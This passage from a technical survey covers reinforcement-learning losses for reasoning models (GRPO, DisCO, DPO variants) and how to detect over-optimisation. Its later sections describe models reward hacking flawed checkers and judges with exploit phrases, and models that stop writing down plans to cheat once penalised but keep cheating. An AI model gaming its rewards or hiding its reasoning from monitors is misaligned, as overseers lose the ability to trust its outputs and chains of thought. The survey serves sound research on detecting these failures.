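$$\beta \max(0,\; \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, P) - \delta)^2$$

with $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$. An ordinary KL penalty pulls on the model at all times, but this one has no effect until the divergence exceeds $\delta$. Li, Lin and colleagues observed a typical divergence of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, well inside the limit. If $\delta$ applies to the average per token, a chain with one coin-flip decision in every 100 tokens could shift that decision from 50% to about 57% before the penalty began. The old model changes with each batch, so the limit doesn't restrict total movement over a long run.

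They trained two distilled DeepSeek models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with eight chains of at most 8,000 tokens per question. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a GRPO variant that lets probabilities rise further than they can fall before clipping, and TRPA applies DPO's loss during reinforcement learning.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
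| None | 37.6% | 51.3% |
| GRPO | 45.7% | 59.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.3% | 57.5% |
| DAPO | 47.3% | 57.0% |
| TRPA | 47.0% | 57.8% |
| DisCO, probability ratio | 52.4% | 62.7% |
| DisCO, average log-probability | 53.3% | 62.5% |
| None, tested with 32,000 tokens | 45.1% | 60.9% |

Models trained with DisCO scored higher than the other trained models on every benchmark. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 40.4% with DisCO and 27.7% with GRPO. Each accuracy is an average over 16 responses per question, which makes it more reliable than a result from a single attempt.

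As the last row shows, allowing the untrained models four times as many tokens raised their averages by 7.5 and 9.6 points. Much of the improvement from every method may therefore come from training the models to finish within 8,000 tokens. The larger model trained with DisCO scored only 1.8 points higher than its untrained version did with the longer limit.

Li, Lin and colleagues tested each model every 200 steps and reported its best result, out of seven for the smaller model and five for the larger. This inflates all the trained averages, especially those of unstable methods. They also tried three values of $\tau$ for DisCO, and ran DAPO without dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose chains all have the same label. They omitted it for fairness, because it roughly triples the sampling required. These choices alone are unlikely to explain DisCO's lead of at least 3.3 points over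 every other method, but the exact size of its advantage remains uncertain.

An ablation supports removing clipping. When the basic version of DisCO used a clipped ratio as its score, the variety of its output collapsed and accuracy was lower. The basic version without clipping still beat every other method in the comparison.

### DPO on fresh chains

Comparing TRPA with GRPO directly tests the claim about GRPO and DPO. Like DPO, TRPA uses the log-ratio to a frozen reference model as its score and has a logistic loss, but it trains on new chains and adds a KL penalty relative to the old model. In experiments by Li, Lin and colleagues, TRPA scored 1.3 points higher than GRPO on the smaller model and 1.4 points lower on the larger one. This fits the view that the two methods are closely related and that neither set of pair weights is clearly better.

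TRPA became unstable late in both runs, after about 1,100 steps on the smaller model and 800 on the larger. Its developers reported 57.0% on AIME 2024 for the larger model, but Li, Lin and colleagues measured 51.0% when they trained it themselves. This six-point gap is larger than many of the differences between methods.

*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) adds a DPO-style term to GRPO. It pairs any two chains from the same group if their rewards differ by more than a set amount, then applies a logistic loss to log-ratios divided by length. Training adjusts the weight of this term to keep its contribution in a target range. The rewards combine correctness with credit for correct format and for stating a well-calibrated confidence. At the published weights, a correct chain earns at least 2.0 points and a wrong one at most 1.9, so correct chains always score higher than wrong ones.

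Yari and Koto trained three models on GSM8K. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt with GRPO and then with AMIR-GRPO.

| Test | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 83.6% → 83.4% | 90.4% → 90.2% | 86.2% → 86.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8% → 2.1% | 4.2% → 5.8% | 3.7% → 5.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% → 32.8% | 45.0% → 47.8% | 29.4% → 35.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 19.0% → 23.1% | 27.4% → 30.2% | 13.9% → 15.8% |
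| Average of all seven tests | 34.1% → 35.5% | 42.5% → 43.8% | 32.4% → 34.2% |

The extra term made almost no difference on GSM8K, which the models were trained on, but it improved every model's score on every other test. The gains are often small. On AIME 2025, with eight attempts at each of 30 problems, the 3B model's 1.3-point gain amounts to three more correct responses. Yari and Koto also found that the best value of DPO's $\beta$ varies with the model and the test, which makes the method harder to use on a new problem.

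With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO loses no information by reducing the many comparisons in a group to one advantage per chain, because those advantages already add up to a comparison of every pair. The stated motivation for the method is that GRPO does lose information this way, but what the extra term changes is the weights. It averages over all pairs in a batch, so a question with four correct chains out of eight contributes 16 correct–wrong pairs, while a question with one contributes seven. This favours questions of medium difficulty more than GRPO does, which is the reverse of DisCO's correction. The term also has no clipping, so it keeps updating the model after GRPO's own updates have stopped.

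Li, Lan and Qi tried to make the comparison more explicit by changing the model's input. When their method computes the current probabilities of a correct chain, it includes the wrong chains in the prompt, and for a wrong chain it includes the correct ones. At test time the model gets only the question. Accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points. But the current probabilities come from a different prompt than the old ones, so the ratios don't start at 1. If the extra text makes a correct chain's steps much easier to predict, clipping could remove their gradient from the first update.

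### Lowering wrong chains without detaching them

Wang and colleagues' undetached losses ruined small Llama models, while GRPO and DisCO lower the probability of wrong reasoning chains and usually improve a model. The methods differ in how they penalize chains, how large each update is and where the chains come from.

In GRPO, the penalty acts on the probability ratio, which can't go below zero, while the average log-probability has no lower limit. As a wrong token becomes less likely during an update, GRPO's gradient on its log-probability shrinks in proportion, and clipping sets it to zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. This limit applies only within one batch, so ten batches that each cut a token's probability by 20% would take it from 50% to about 5%.

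Small updates can also work. Li, Lan and Qi measured log-ratios to a reference model late in training. The log-ratios were higher for correct chains than for wrong ones, by an average of 0.27 in Qwen3-4B and 0.56 in Phi-4-mini. If these are totals for whole chains, as in their formula, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would have barely started to reduce its weights at such margins. By contrast, the gradient of Wang and colleagues' pooled loss stays large until the average log-probabilities differ by several units.

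With fresh samples, training penalises a wrong chain in proportion to how often the model writes it, and stops once the model no longer does. With stored chains, training penalises the same text in every pass, even after the model would no longer produce it. Fresh samples also expose new failures. If lowering the probability of wrong chains raises that of broken output, such as the endless "24 pieces / 1.50", later batches will contain that output, the answer check will mark it wrong, and training will penalise it too, whereas a stored dataset has no examples of it.

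The identity for $\nabla p$ depends on this proportionality. When chains are sampled from the current model, lowering the probability of wrong ones raises the total probability of correct answers on average, even if some of the sampled correct chains become less likely. This is no longer guaranteed once the frequencies of the stored chains stop matching the model's own.

None of these experiments trains the same loss on both fresh and stored chains with everything else fixed, so we partly have to infer how much each factor matters. DisCO shows that clipping isn't necessary if something else limits the updates. Fresh chains don't always prevent collapse, since the search agents collapsed under plain GRPO. Yao et al., in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, argue that methods like GRPO can also be adapted to chains from an older model. They recommend restraining the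 updates and choosing or weighting the data deliberately.

Generating fresh chains was a major part of the training expense at every scale examined in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*. One compromise is to take several steps on each batch. Li, Lin and colleagues sampled chains for 128 questions at a time and split them across four updates, so the chains were at most three updates old.

### Learning from wrong chains alone

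The identity also explains how a model could learn without any correct chains. Rearranging it gives

$$\bar g_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

On average, lowering the probability of newly sampled wrong chains moves the model in the same direction as raising the probability of newly sampled correct ones. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, an average wrong chain gives a signal nine times as strong as an average correct one, and at 10% the ratio is reversed. If the model never gets the question right, the average gradient over its wrong chains is zero, so penalising them all adds only noise. GRPO therefore loses little by skipping groups that are entirely wrong because the model cannot solve the question.

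This argument covers only the average effect of one small step, and the noise can accumulate over many steps. That may be why Qwen3-8B-Base eventually wrote garbled text when Tang and colleagues trained it only on wrong chains.

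## Detecting when the score no longer tracks good reasoning

Over-optimisation occurs when a stand-in measure keeps improving after the quality it stands for has levelled off or begun to fall. Training with a ranking loss relies on three stand-ins. The model's own score stands in for the quality of a chain, and an answer checker or judge stands in for someone who knows which chain is better. When researchers choose which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to keep, they use a benchmark as a stand-in for general ability. Each can fail on its own, so researchers need more than one measurement to detect all three failures.

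### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its output the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised language models against these smaller models, the proxies, and tracked the gold reward.

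They optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Either way, the gold reward first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves are approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

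The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to DPO's. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses (a KL divergence of about 6), and it still held at 60,000 responses (about 10).

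Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. Replacing a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a six-billion-parameter one barely changed where quality peaked. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same gain, so a KL distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

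The fall in quality requires errors in the proxy that get worse as the model moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. Individual answers to one riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show such errors. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, on average by half as much.

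| Responses sampled | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge, so it too is only a stand-in for what people want. The curves therefore don't measure any gap between the gold reward and what people want.

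Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality without a reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, comparing DPO with SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, and IPO, which penalises the squared distance from a fixed margin. GPT-4 judged the results against the dataset's summaries. With loose limits on KL divergence, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, with a standard error of up to three points, so the general shape is more reliable than the exact position of any peak.

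More recent work asks how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Moving further than about $\log M$ brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The slow growth is well supported, but the square root is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well and sometimes slightly better.

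Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished responses rather than training a language model against the proxy. Zhang and colleagues' Thinking Reward Model has had only a mild test of this kind, because choosing the best of 16 attempts corresponds to a divergence of at most 1.8.

### The model's own score

The score fails most visibly when text becomes more predictable without becoming better. A language model usually assigns high probability to a phrase it has just repeated several times. Suppose a 100-token chain scores −0.4 and then repeats itself for another 100 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.02. The average rises to −0.21, so the chain with the repetition outranks the same chain without it. Judged by score alone, output like the endless "24 pieces / 1.50" would therefore look like an improvement.

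Assessment accuracy isn't a safe alternative, because it rose in the RRHF experiments while task accuracy fell. Across many DPO and SLiC training runs, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the share of pairs that a model's log-ratios ranked correctly and its win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. This weakens Wang and colleagues' original argument for training on scores, which relied on a correlation across models of two sizes.

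The training loss didn't predict win rates either. The probability of preferred responses is more useful, but a fall in it isn't always a bad sign. In the same experiments, win rates rose at first as that probability fell, and dropped only once it had fallen further. Guo and colleagues describe the harmful case as reward hacking without a reward model, because the loss looks good while the model drifts towards text outside the data.

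Some methods use the model's own judgement as the label. Majority voting treats the most common answer in a group as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority, so most were still correctly marked wrong. With longer training, the answers converge and this happens less often. In another run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

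### Length

Length is an easy feature to exploit because raters and reward models often rate longer answers higher. Rafailov and colleagues tried to predict each response's log-ratio from its length alone. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models with tighter limits on KL divergence. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity to learn relies more on simple features. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the balance between length and quality, but over-optimisation still occurred.

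GRPO can encourage longer wrong chains even when the checker ignores length. It divides each chain's update by the chain's length, so with the same advantage, each token in a 1,000-token wrong chain gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in a 100-token wrong chain gets. Among correct chains, tokens in shorter ones are reinforced more strongly. The average length over all chains can hide these opposite effects, so it helps to track correct and wrong chains separately. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length.

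When response length is limited, a model can gain accuracy just by finishing sooner, which may have happened in several experiments described earlier. Gupta and Joshi also report that penalising unfinished responses adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out of training helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. Researchers should therefore record the share of responses that reach the limit alongside accuracy.

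### Exploited checkers and judges

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example when they treat "0.5" as different from "1/2". Judge models tend to accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

If the errors are random, they mostly slow learning down. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong chain and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. The difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong chains is then

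$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

instead of 1. The language model's $J$ on MATH-500 is 0.50, so about half of the signal survives. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the error rates to correct the updates. They estimate $\rho^-$ during training by sending some rejected answers to a second checker. The correction assumes that errors don't depend on what a chain contains, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of it on errors that a model can exploit.

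Those exploitable errors do the most damage. If a phrase or format makes the checker accept a wrong chain, training makes the model use it more often. The table gives examples from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Source of the reward | What the model learned to produce | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker with a planted flaw that rewards "python" | the word "python" | accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker |
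| Judge model that common opening phrases can fool | "Thought Process:" | 94% of outputs |
| Judge model with yes-or-no verdicts | mostly empty responses | collapse in 5 of 10 runs on MATH |
| Logic checker that tests only the predicted labels | lists of labels instead of a general rule | reward and true performance separated from about step 250 |
| Programming tests that miss some errors | no exploit that spread | reward up by 8.4 points, held-out accuracy essentially unchanged |

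The last row shows that a checker can make mistakes that the model doesn't learn to exploit. An exploit spreads only if the model produces it often enough to be rewarded and its average reward is higher than that of the alternatives. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right. Output that the checker always accepts scores 0.4 above the model's average, so GRPO reinforces it. Output with no solution that passes half the time scores 0.1 below that average, so GRPO suppresses it. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, found that a trigger that worked only half the time didn't spread.

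Checks done before training can miss these problems because the model's output changes during training. In one experiment from the survey, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. The experiment didn't involve reinforcement learning, but it is a good reason to measure errors on the current model's reasoning chains.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes tracking the reward-correctness gap, which is the checker's average reward minus the share of chains that pass a stricter check. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected chains can cancel out in this gap. If 60% of chains are correct, a checker that accepts 15% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones has a gap of zero, although it mislabels 12% of all chains. The two error rates therefore need to be reported separately.

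Using several judges helps less than it seems, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading judge models provided only about two independent votes. Training a judge on known exploits worked better. It prevented all eight collapses in one set of experiments, but another search found new exploits that fooled the improved judges 9 to 31% of the time.

### What detaching can't fix

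Detaching the scores of wrong chains doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose n2 in the running example contains no solution, but the checker accepts it because of its format. The detached pooled loss then treats n1 as the only wrong chain and raises the scores of the other three, including n2.

| Checker | Push on p1 | Push on p2 | Push on n1 | Push on n2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
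| Accepts n2 | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0 | −0.28 |

Because of the false label, n2 receives 36% of the total upward push, more than p1's 24%. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and the boundary term have the same weakness. The boundary term would limit how far training lowers n1, but it would still raise n2.

Sampling all the chains once, as Wang and colleagues did, at least limits how often the mistake can enter the training data. If the model samples new chains each round, the mistake can become more common. Suppose 1% of a model's chains contain an exploit that always passes, and half of the others are correct. If each round trains the model to reproduce the mix of accepted chains, the odds of the exploit double every round, and its share reaches 56% after seven rounds. If 90% of the other chains were correct, its share would reach only about 2%. In practice, training would also make the other chains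 more accurate, but the calculation shows why exploits spread most easily on hard questions, where few chains earn a reward legitimately.

Occasional accurate labels don't necessarily stop the process. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker at every tenth step meant that some runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

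### Better single attempts without new solutions

A model can lose variety in training even when the checker is perfect. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO to train a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. They measured pass@$N$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. Training clearly improved pass@$N$ for $N$ from 1 to 16, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model did worse than the original.

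In an invented example with two questions, a model answers the first correctly 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, the rates are 70% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 35%, but the average chance of solving a question within 512 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

To find the cause, He and colleagues sorted the sampled proofs for each problem by their probability under the original model. GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest ones. Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays slightly less for correct proofs that the model finds more probable:

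$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the group size, and a higher rank means a less likely proof. Invalid proofs still get no reward. Taking several gradient steps per batch also helped. The first steps raise the probabilities of the likely proofs to GRPO's clipping limit, so the later steps act on the others.

During one pass through 9,600 training problems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model solved 7,707 problems and ordinary GRPO solved 7,860. GRPO with the unlikeliness reward and a second pass over each batch solved 8,065. That version also had a KL penalty five times as strong, but He et al. report that the stronger penalty alone didn't improve pass@$N$ substantially.

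Loss of variety is easy to miss in an average. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained on their own judgements lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Comparing results problem by problem would have revealed the losses.

Accuracy over many attempts is a poor measure for multiple-choice questions because random guessing among five options succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time. For AQUA-RAT and ECQA, counting different valid solutions would be more informative. Even on questions with numerical answers, some successes will come from faulty steps, so reading a few of the rare chains that pass is worthwhile.

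### The benchmark that picks the checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Wang and colleagues compared eleven values of $\beta$ on validation sets as small as 400 questions. If all eleven were equally good, with accuracies near 40% and independent errors, the highest score would overstate the true accuracy by almost 4 points on average. In practice the overstatement is smaller, because all the settings answer the same questions and so their errors are correlated. Wang and colleagues also reported their results on separate test questions, which avoids this bias. The bias remains when the best checkpoint's score is reported on the same benchmark used to select it.

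A model can also score well on a benchmark because it has memorised the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training the Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer benchmark. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help, and memorised test problems are only one explanation. Whatever the cause, gains on older mathematics benchmarks are weak evidence that a particular loss improves reasoning in Qwen models. Much of the newer research on training losses relies on these models. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use Qwen.

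Two controls would help. One is a run with random rewards, which shows how much of the improvement does not depend on the labels. The other is a test on questions published after the model's training data was collected, preferably with more than one model family.

When a judge model scores the benchmark, responses that exploit the training judge's flaws may also get inflated scores in testing. In a creative writing experiment, training against a judge that reasons before giving a verdict produced responses that also got inflated scores from the stronger judge meant to measure true quality. These responses won 89.6% of comparisons on a public benchmark. Detecting this problem would require human readers or an exact check.

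### Pressure on the readability of chains

People can read a model's chain of thought to look for shortcuts, mistakes or attempts to cheat the checker. This works only if the chain contains the reasoning that produced the answer. Training can unintentionally make the chain a less accurate record of that reasoning.

Training on an answer label indirectly affects the chain, because it reinforces whatever text comes before an accepted answer, whether or not a person can follow it. The same parameters produce the chain and the answer, so training on one can also change the other. The checker's mistakes can also affect how a model writes. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

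Using a judge to score the chain puts direct training pressure on its text, and the judge can reward only what is written there. Suppose two chains for the problem about Kate's crayon muffins both multiply 3 boxes by 8 pieces to get 24 muffins. One includes an admission that the multiplication just happens to give the right number. The other includes an invented explanation that boxes times pieces always gives the number of muffins. Both match the answer label. A judge that deducts points for visible faults may score the second chain higher, and training would then make the invented explanation more likely and the useful admission less likely.

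Experiments have found that penalising models for writing down plans to cheat can teach them to leave out the plan and keep cheating. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, rephrasing a language model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from training against a process reward model, so much of the apparent improvement came from wording. Training on the thought-level pairs of Peng and colleagues removes "wait" and "check", and could also remove signs of doubt that a reader would find useful.

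Arunkumar V (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, directly measured the effect on the reasons a model cited when deciding whether to authorise requests. The rules were simple enough for a program to list every minimal set of reasons that justified a decision. One flawed checker rewarded sufficient reasons but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so the model padded its lists. The model's reward ended at 0.940, while the true faithfulness of its reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With only 96 test cases, the size of the drop is uncertain, but padding is an obvious way to satisfy such a check while telling the reader less.

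Developers can remove the direct pressure on reasoning chains to score well by showing the judge only the final response, but the judge then can't detect a faulty step behind a right answer. Developers could still use a separate judge to inspect chains, as long as its scores don't enter the reward. If they repeatedly discard checkpoints that this judge scores poorly, they start selecting for chains that it scores well, so some human review should also be kept out of checkpoint selection.

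### What to monitor

The starting model should take the same tests before training, to provide a baseline for later results. The chains checked by hand should be a random sample of those the checker accepted. If 100 of them show no faults, the true fault rate among accepted chains could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

| Measure | Warning sign | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task accuracy on held-out questions | It stalls or falls while the loss or reward improves. | Return to the last good checkpoint, then test the labels and the strength of the downward push separately. |
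| Assessment accuracy on newly sampled chains | It rises while task accuracy falls. | Stop using it to choose checkpoints. Detach the wrong chains' scores or give the ranking loss less weight. |
| Probability of correct chains | It falls, and new samples contain fewer correct answers. | Detach or limit the downward push, or add a likelihood term. If new samples are still correct, keep watching. |
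| Length of correct and wrong chains | Wrong chains get longer, or more chains reach the limit. | Compare accuracy at several length limits and check how the loss divides by length. |
| Repetition | More chains repeat a phrase or equation until they reach the limit. | Pause training, reduce the downward push and remove repetitive chains from the candidates. |
| Accuracy over many tries, question by question | It falls below the starting model's, or solved questions become unsolvable. | Stop earlier or give rare correct chains more weight. |
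| Checker's verdicts against a stricter check | The checker accepts more wrong chains, especially ones with a shared phrase or format. | Repair the checker, relabel stored chains and restart from before the exploit spread. |
| Hand-checked reasoning | More right answers follow from faulty steps, or chains leave out the step that determined the answer. | Correct the labels, and stop rewarding chains for how they look to a judge. |
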